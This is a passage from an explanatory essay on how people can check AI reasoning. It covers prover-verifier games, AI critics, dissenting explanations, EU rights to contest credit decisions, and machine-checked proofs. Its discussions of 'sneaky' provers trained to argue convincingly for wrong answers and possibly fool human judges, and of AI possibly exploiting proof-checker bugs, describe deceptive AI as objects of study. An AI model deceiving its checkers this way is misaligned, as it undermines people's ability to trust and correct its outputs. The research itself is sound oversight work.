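For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 judgments, again allowing 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well on these as they had on the original model's solutions, although the new model solved many more problems. The improvement for people was somewhat surprising because the training had used only a small model's scores.

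OpenAI reports that the game achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60% for the game and 80% for training for correctness alone. This *legibility tax* is the accuracy lost when developers train a model to be checkable as well as correct.

The human test is less informative about deception because its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's mistakes. Only a pilot with ten people used the sneaky prover's solutions, and they caught fewer flaws in later rounds. This trend is consistent with the sneaky prover having learned to fool people, not just the verifier, but practice or fatigue may have affected it because people judged the rounds in order over a month. Someone who reads only the final solution is relying on the developers to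 have supplied the helpful prover's version.

The time limit also made the judges weaker, because most adults can solve these problems with a few minutes and a pencil. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a solution quicker to check, which is useful, but it doesn't show that people can check a solution they could never have produced.

The result also depended on the verifier's size. The successful runs used verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution gave a man's age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people again found the text hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a tiny verifier can't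 check anything and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Nobody knows which size of verifier would best represent a doctor or a civil servant.

### A solver and a separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to be readable could interfere with solving the problem. To avoid losing accuracy this way, they suggested having one model solve the problem without that pressure and a second turn the result into a readable proof.

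Kim and Lee built this version by first training a *solver* for correctness alone and then leaving it unchanged. A *translator* receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. In its "faithful" role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its "sneaky" role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training alternates between translator and verifier as before. "Faithful" here means only that the two final answers match, so the translation may not reflect the solver's real reasoning.

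At any equilibrium of this game, the translator provably always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every incorrect solution. Conversely, any translator and verifier with those properties form an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium or that the solver is right.

Kim and Lee used a solver and translator with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. They tested these models on 1,024 grade-school problems and ran their own version of the original game, in which one model both solves each problem and explains the solution.

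| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy loss almost disappeared. That isn't very surprising, since the translator receives the answer and is rewarded for repeating it. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% probably also overstates the advantage, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have caused much of its loss.

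Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so it remains uncertain whether the translations are legible. One of their examples gives reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Any reader can supply the missing addition here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader needed help with.

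The theorem permits this because it counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy the theorem by checking only the final answer, even if the explanation were nonsense. In practice, a verifier needs the explanation only if it is too weak to solve the problem itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, may be able to add 42 and 126 without help.

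A translator that has to support the solver's answer must also defend the solver's mistakes, and in this experiment the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee subtract points when the translation of a wrong answer gets an above-average score from the verifier. But a below-average score loses a flat 2 points, and with four attempts per problem, the penalty for an above-average score is always smaller. The translator therefore still does better when its argument for a wrong answer looks convincing. The design relies on the verifier to catch these arguments, and a person reading alone has no verifier unless the developers provide one.

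Training for checkable reasoning may not have to reduce accuracy, even for a single model. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point and had a smaller model continue it. The first model earned extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 92.0%, compared with 89.4% when the reward was for correctness alone, and accuracy on a hard competition set was 14.8%, compared with 11.6%. The training did not include an adversary, however, and reasoning that helps a reader finish a correct solution may not help them find the flaw in an incorrect one.

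### What carries over from school mathematics

Grade-school math problems suit this kind of training unusually well because each has one known answer and a reader can check each step with arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues need the known answers to decide which solutions to reward. A biopsy may eventually show whether a diagnosis was right, but a housing policy may never have a known answer, because its effects take years to appear and people disagree about which effects they want. The hope is that a model trained on questions with known answers will also write checkable reasoning about questions without them, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

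Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, provide some evidence about other subjects. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each to see how soon they could reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). One exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which produced the most useful reasoning and was among the four most accurate models.

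They then asked whether useful reasoning is also easier to check. A larger model planted errors in some of the reasoning, and a weak model had to flag the flawed cases. The table shows how strongly the usefulness of a model's reasoning correlated with the share of the weak model's flags that were correct, before and after controlling for length.

| Subject | Correlation | After allowing for length |
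|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In mathematics, more useful reasoning also helped the weak model catch a larger share of the errors. In logic, it reduced false alarms but didn't help the model catch more errors. In graduate science, the relationship disappeared after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, since a reader can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact about chemistry from the text. Medicine is full of such facts, so a non-specialist can't tell from clear writing alone whether a drug has the side effect on which a diagnosis depends.

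A stricter format can help with some of this. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a finished answer as a series of small changes to a list of what is known so far, without training the model that wrote the answer. Each change needs a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the question, and AI checkers examine each one separately. The system certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and about 96 of those answers were right.

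They also tested the format on 95 proofs with planted errors. Checkers using it caught 90.6% of hidden premises, compared with 62.5% for checkers that judged each proof as a whole. The format made no difference to how often checkers caught arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. Hidden premises are common in advice and policy arguments, so this is one of the more promising results for those fields. But Saldivar and Slivinski note that their method can miss a misreading of the question or a term whose meaning shifts gradually between steps. The human debater with the iceberg exploited such a shift.

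A person might not need to follow the whole argument if they could test selected parts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such tests justify accepting a claim. Their example is a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements in a schedule. If the schedule violates one of 50 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the violation. More checks catch more false claims, but each is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. A reviewer who wrongly fails a sound item one time in 50 and makes 30 checks will pass a perfect schedule only about 55% of the time.

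The calculation requires a known minimum chance that a check will expose a false claim. The organiser knows this minimum because the list of requirements is complete and the choice is random. Nobody can give a similar minimum for a follow-up question to an AI system about a diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues had AI models play both parts on difficult science questions, the answers that survived questioning were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

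### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

The approach depends on small models and people finding the same text easy to check. The best evidence that they do comes from the 75 contractors, but one study of a related question suggests otherwise. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events and asked 100 people to rate the same kinds of text. Training on raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 produced the best results in three of the four models, but people rated that reasoning 3.46 out of 5 for how easily they could follow each step, compared with 4.54 for summaries of it and 4.84 for short explanations generated by a fixed procedure.

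These findings don't directly contradict each other. Bhambri and colleagues measured what small models learned from a text, whereas the prover-verifier game rewards solutions that a small model can check. People can also rate a text as clear and still miss its errors. In addition, Kirchner and colleagues started from a model trained partly on mathematics written by people, and penalised it slightly for drifting from that starting point. Their game may have kept human-style writing readable without being able to create readable writing from scratch. If so, it might work less well in fields where the solver's reasoning has no human examples to imitate.

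A direct test would use decisions whose correct answers became known later, such as diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and readers who couldn't have made those decisions themselves, such as doctors from other specialties. Four groups of readers would get the same answers from the solver. One group would see only the answers, and the others would also see an explanation: the solver's raw reasoning, a rewrite by an ordinary model asked to explain clearly, or a rewrite by a translator trained against a small verifier. The ordinary model's rewrite is an important control because it might give readers most of the benefit without special training.

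Some cases would need to contain wrong answers defended by a translator trained to deceive, and others the solver's own mistakes. The researchers would record separately how often readers accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones, since a text that made readers more suspicious of every answer would improve only the second figure. They would also give the small verifier the same cases to see whether it missed the same errors as the readers. Training one translator on mathematics and another on diagnoses would show whether legibility carries over between subjects.

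Such an experiment needn't be very large. If readers of the plain rewrite rejected 60% of wrong answers and readers of the trained translations rejected 70%, about 360 judgments of wrong answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each reader judged several cases. Strong support for the approach would be trained translations that beat the plain rewrites on deceptive cases without making readers reject more right answers. If the verifier's accuracy rose from round to round while the doctors' stayed the same, the training would be tailoring the text to small models.

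## The case for critics, dissenting explanations and a right to contest

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a loan of €10,000. The lender's AI system recommends refusing it because her income fell by 40% over the last three months and her credit record shows a missed payment. A loan officer has a few minutes to accept or overrule the recommendation. In a debate, a second system would try to win the argument for granting the loan. Some researchers think a second system can be useful without winning if it shows the officer a mistake, or another way to read the file, before the officer decides.

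A *critic* only has to point out flaws. It might flag that a client paid a large invoice two days after the three months ended, and that the electrician's income hardly fell if the invoice is counted. The officer can check this on a bank statement. A *dissenting explanation* explains why another model would have granted the loan. The electrician may also want to contest the refusal herself, since she knows things that aren't in the file, perhaps that the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name.

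### Critics that look for flaws

In an early test of critics at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) used human-written examples to train language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one case, a summary describes the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game.

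They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. People who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. Someone who accepts every criticism will also report more flaws, so the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some of the summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly mistakes. The task was fairly easy, though, and took people ten minutes at most.

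Computer code is harder to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT flagged that a folder whose name started the same way could also pass. Spotting this flaw takes some experience, but a programmer who reads the comment can quickly confirm it.

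Training a critic is hard because people who can't find a bug can't tell that a critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code and describe them. The programmers were told to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the code, knowing what the bug was. A separate model learned to predict these ratings, and training made the critic more likely to write the kinds of critique that scored well.

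The resulting critic caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

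### Invented flaws and the cost of checking

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. People who edited its critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own. This fits the modest view, since the human judge only has to reject false criticisms, not find the flaws. But these judges were programmers who could run the code. A loan officer can check an invoice against a bank statement, but can't test a loan before deciding on it.

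McAleese and colleagues found that a critic which makes more claims catches more real bugs and also invents more. Developers therefore have to choose a balance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for a later code reviewer. They wanted each comment to be worth the reader's time, on average:

*value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F*

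Here *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what the reader saves if it is, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the further harm from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is more than 37.5%. If the bug would waste only twenty minutes, that chance must be more than 75%. A critic should therefore be more willing to raise a doubtful problem if it is serious.

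OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It also let the reviewer search the whole project and run code, which reduced both missed bugs and false alarms. By October 2025 the system was handling over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that people find the comments worth reading, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

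The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might overlook its own kinds of mistake. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on purely AI-written changes and 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, but neither figure includes bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing. The researchers also warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

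Reviewing scientific papers is a test closer to ordinary reasoning. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. The AI made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but its correct ones were more often important and well supported. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and this limit may have helped the AI reviewers keep to their best points.

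About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI reviewers also lost track of long papers, misunderstood the conventions of specialised fields and exaggerated minor problems. Similarly, *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that AI review of 20 computer-architecture papers recovered most of the human reviewers' comments but raised many non-issues. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that AI code reviewers dwell on style and pay too little attention to correctness and security.

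Adding more critics is a limited remedy. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI critics offers less variety than its size suggests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found diminishing returns from repeating an AI code audit and pooling the results, and each repetition can add false alarms.

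Some errors come from missing information. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect AI comments to undocumented project knowledge. A critic that sees only the electrician's file also lacks the information it needs to catch an error caused by her common name.

### When a critic can't show what is wrong

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to point out the flaw. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model scored each summary for how likely it was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The scores picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap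 didn't shrink as the models grew larger.

The scores did better than the critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The scores may have done better on summaries because a model can recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes and give the summary a low score without finding anything wrong with it.

A loan critic might similarly rate the electrician's refusal as probably wrong because it resembles refusals that officers later reversed. The lender could show the officer that rating, but the officer would be trusting the critic's track record, with nothing in the file to check. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't deal with problems a model can't put into words.

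A critic may not need to be as capable as the system it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that comments from weaker models improved stronger models' answers, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. But in those tests, the stronger model read the comments and decided how to use them. A loan officer who can't tell a good comment from a bad one might gain much less.

### Dissenting explanations

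A single explanation can make people more careful or more gullible. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) cites two studies with opposite results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI help with tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) that used mazes, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

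The difference probably comes from what people could check. Anyone can trace a suggested path through a maze and see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a review can make a prediction look reasonable, but they can't prove it correct. Most reasons for refusing a loan are more like the highlighted words than the maze path.

Reingold and colleagues tested whether a second, opposing explanation would help in such cases. They showed 178 people 20 hotel reviews and asked which were genuine and which were written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Everyone saw the predictions of a model that was 87% accurate on reviews in general. The researchers chose reviews on which a second model, with 79% accuracy, disagreed with the main one. The main model was wrong about 8 of the 20.

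| Group | What people saw besides the main model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | Nothing |
| One explanation | Highlighted words that supported the prediction |
| Dissenting explanation | The same words, plus the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words |
| Both sides from one model | Words for and against the prediction, all from the main model |

People who saw the dissenting explanation followed significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw one explanation. They also followed fewer than people who saw both sides from a single model, so having more to read can't fully explain the difference. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that dissent reduced overreliance without making people reject too many correct predictions.

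The accuracy figures are also consistent with dissent making people more distrustful of all predictions, right or wrong. If people rejected every prediction 10 percentage points more often, they would correct 0.8 of the 8 errors and spoil 1.2 of the 12 correct predictions. Their accuracy would fall by only 2 points, which a study with about 45 people per group would be unlikely to detect. If the main model had been right at its usual rate of 87%, the same distrust would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Reingold and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a stronger model and more examples.

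How the dissent arises also matters. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews in the test set, so a disagreement was a reason to look more closely. But Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to produce dissent on demand, such as retraining a model on the single disputed case until its prediction changes. This worked for about 80% of reviews, with little loss of overall accuracy. A lender could use this method to take almost any refused loan and produce a model that would grant it. The officer would see the best opposing reasons, but the disagreement would not be evidence that the refusal was wrong.

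For image classifiers, the opposing reasons can be parts of the picture. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) sets up a game in which two players take turns citing visual features for and against the classifier's label. If the classifier labels a picture as a cat, one player might cite the ears and the other the muzzle. The features come from the classifier's own internal representation, so the game can show where the classifier is uncertain, but unlike a second model that disagrees, it provides no independent judgment of what the animal is.

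### When more text gets in the way

A loan officer with forty files may skim a critique, or believe a bad one because it is well written. More text can do harm in both cases, and its effect depends partly on when people see it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with help from a simulated AI assistant that was right about two thirds of the time. After each decision, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

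In a study by Srinivasan and Thomason, when a user's trust was high, the assistant added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. Compared with giving no reasons, this reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20% at those moments. Showing the reasons every time helped less. In one version, with an overconfident assistant, high-trust users who always saw the reasons did worse than those who never saw them. The researchers suspect that people stop reading the warnings closely when they always appear.

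A ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Each group had only 20 to 30 people. The method would be hard to use in a bank, because a loan officer learns whether a borrower repaid only after months or years, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Srinivasan and Thomason also couldn't infer people's trust accurately from their behaviour alone.

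Other studies give more reason for doubt. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice that was right 75% of the time, varying its detail and whether it came with written explanations. This changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Telling the loan officer that "grant" was the runner-up would therefore probably not be enough to help them catch a wrong denial.

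A critique can also draw attention to the wrong issue. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique may influence which issues human supervisors notice. For example, if a critique leads an officer to spend five minutes on the late invoice, the officer may never ask about the missed payment.

These findings favour short comments that give the reader something to check, shown only when there is a specific reason to doubt the decision. The best evidence that such comments help is that people found more of the hidden flaws in the summaries with no noticeable drop in the quality of their criticisms. Dissenting explanations have weaker support, since they may leave the officer with two plausible explanations and no way to choose between them.

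### The right to contest a decision

The electrician has a different need from the officer, because the decision is already made and she wants to change it. European law gives her some help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

| Law | What it gives the person affected |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 13 to 15 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and consequences |
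| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and, where the law allows them, a right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, for certain high-risk uses |

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation, because the phrase appears only in its introductory recitals. An Austrian case has made the position clearer. A phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to "understand and challenge the automated decision" (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

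According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it claims that some information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Putting a person in charge of a decision can weaken the right to contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that the right in Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose officer genuinely weighs each recommendation, perhaps with a critic's help, may therefore fall outside it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 credit scoring case, which limits this gap. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make based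 on a system's output, but it gives a right to an explanation, not a right to contest.

These rules are still changing. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main compliance deadline for a group of high-risk systems by 16 months. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, also includes amendments to the GDPR.

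Even a full explanation may not help the electrician much if the lender writes it. The lender has an interest in giving reasons that support the refusal, and Zhou and Joachims' search for statements about defendants showed how easy it is to find true reasons for either verdict. A letter about her fall in income could be accurate and still leave out the invoice that arrived two days later. To oppose the decision, she needs the records the lender used, so she can spot the other woman's missed payment. Knowing how the lender treated similar applicants would also help her.

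*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that explanations alone don't equip people to contest decisions, and that the GDPR arguably entitles people to further evidence. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should require decisions to be justifiable rather than require explanations of the AI system. A justification would give the electrician reasons she could challenge. But if those reasons didn't produce the refusal, refuting them may achieve little, because the same model could refuse her again and the lender could find new reasons.

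### Arguments with a structure

One way to stop the lender from changing its reasons is to make it set out its argument in a form that others can attack point by point. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes the case for explanations of this kind in law. The usual mathematical basis is a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It treats a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. In the electrician's case, the dispute over the missed payment might look like this:

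| Argument | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. The lender should refuse, because her record shows a missed payment. | | Rejected |
| B. The missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. | A | Accepted |
| C. The date of birth on the record matches hers. | B | Rejected |
| D. The credit agency copied that date from her loan application. | C | Accepted |

The results come from a simple procedure that accepts every argument nobody attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. Nobody attacks D, so C fails. C was the only attack on B, so B stands and A fails. The lender can now answer B or D, or rely on the fall in income, which the electrician can attack with the late invoice. It can't simply repeat that her record shows a missed payment.

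This structure makes the dispute easier to follow, and a second system could help either side find the next attack. But the procedure takes the arguments and attacks as given. Someone still has to decide whether the agency copied the date, and whether that would defeat C.

The structure also suits decisions that rest on a few distinct reasons. A credit model may instead add up 200 weak signals, each lowering the electrician's score slightly. She could show that ten of them were wrong, and the model might still recommend refusing the loan.

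## The view that some reasoning must be checked by machine because no one can follow it

The electrician's lender could explain its refusal in a letter that listed all 200 signals and the weight its model gave to each. The letter would be accurate, but few people could tell from it why the lender had refused her. A letter that named only the two largest signals would be easy to follow, but it would leave out the other 198, which together might have decided the outcome.

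In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and understandable to people. A decision may depend on more factors inside the system than a person can keep track of, and any explanation short enough to understand would then have to leave some of them out.

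Complete accuracy is a demanding standard. A forecaster who says that a cold front brought the rain leaves out nearly everything about the air, but the explanation is still good. Omissions matter when the missing details would change the decision, for example if the 198 small signals together outweighed the two large ones. But someone who sees only the short explanation can't tell whether it omits anything important.

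When no one can follow the reasoning, one response is to rely on a machine to check it. Yampolskiy has doubts about this too, since someone then has to verify the verifier. In November 2026 mathematicians had to deal with both reasoning they could not follow and the need to verify the machine that checked it.

### A proof nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628. Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the size of the formula's error depends on where a function called zeta equals zero. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part of exactly ½, which puts them all on one line. If he was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root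 of the number up to which primes are counted.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. He released it as a *formal proof*, written in a language that lets a computer program check every step, rather than as a paper. It consisted of about 17 million lines in the language Lean, spread over 175,187 files. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that an AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge was still absorbing the mathematics himself. Reading that version at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about seventeen months.

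*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also describes a very different proof that appeared on the same day. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI on a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Experts could read Masullo's proof but had not been able to tell from reading it whether it was right, while mathematicians were confident within a day that Alpöge's unreadable proof was correct.

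### The four checks

Lean has a small central program, the *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. This check doesn't require understanding the argument. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they had confirmed, following a list of questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on 12 November.

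They confirmed that the statement was right. Lean can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose the code had proved only that every zero with a real part greater than 1 lies on Riemann's line. That is true and easy to prove, because there are no such zeros. Alpöge's theorem uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so Loeffler and Stoll could hardly have worded it to suit this proof.

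The library also had to *compile*, meaning that Lean could process every file without an error. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because anyone can make a false theorem compile by adding it as an axiom.

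Then the communities had to check that the code proved *that* statement. In a library of this size, an altered definition could turn a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" into something trivial. So they wrote a separate file containing the statement and relying only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both reported an exact match.

Lastly, the proof had to be *valid*, which meant that the checker itself had to be reliable. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen one try unless asked to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to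 be in the others.

Breitner had also just created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, as long as set theory is sound. Some program still had to check con-leche's own proof, so the regress doesn't disappear completely. But an error in Alpöge's proof would have had to get past con-leche, Lean's kernel and several other checkers. The communities ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

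Sutherland's log shows how mechanical the process was. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and a checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in just under 28 minutes. A third checker stopped on five files because their calculations exceeded its default limit, and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition. Neither event was evidence of a mistake in the proof, but someone had to know enough about the software to see that.

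### What a person still has to understand

Someone who wants to rely on the result has to understand what Alpöge proved, but not how. The map in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Mathlib's version is that if zeta equals zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exception for 1 is there because zeta is infinite at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

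The sentence is short because it uses terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere. Sutherland's file of the claims without their proofs still included 51,692 definitions and theorems. If Mathlib had defined zeta wrongly, every checker would still have accepted the proof, which would have been about the wrong function. Few people will read all those definitions, but there is other evidence that they are right. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used Mathlib's theory of these functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about primes. That would have been difficult if the definition were badly wrong.

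Alpöge also proved similar claims about a larger family of functions, and wrote those statements for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of the statements cover zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Both would be false if "greater than" were changed to "at least", because some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. A reader has to notice a difference of one symbol to know what the theorem claims.

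### Whether a proof has to give insight

Some philosophers and mathematicians think this kind of checking misses the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, because proofs free mathematicians from having to take anyone's word for a result. In principle, a reader can work through the argument alone and see that it holds. They accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but people can find the mistakes because they understand the proofs.

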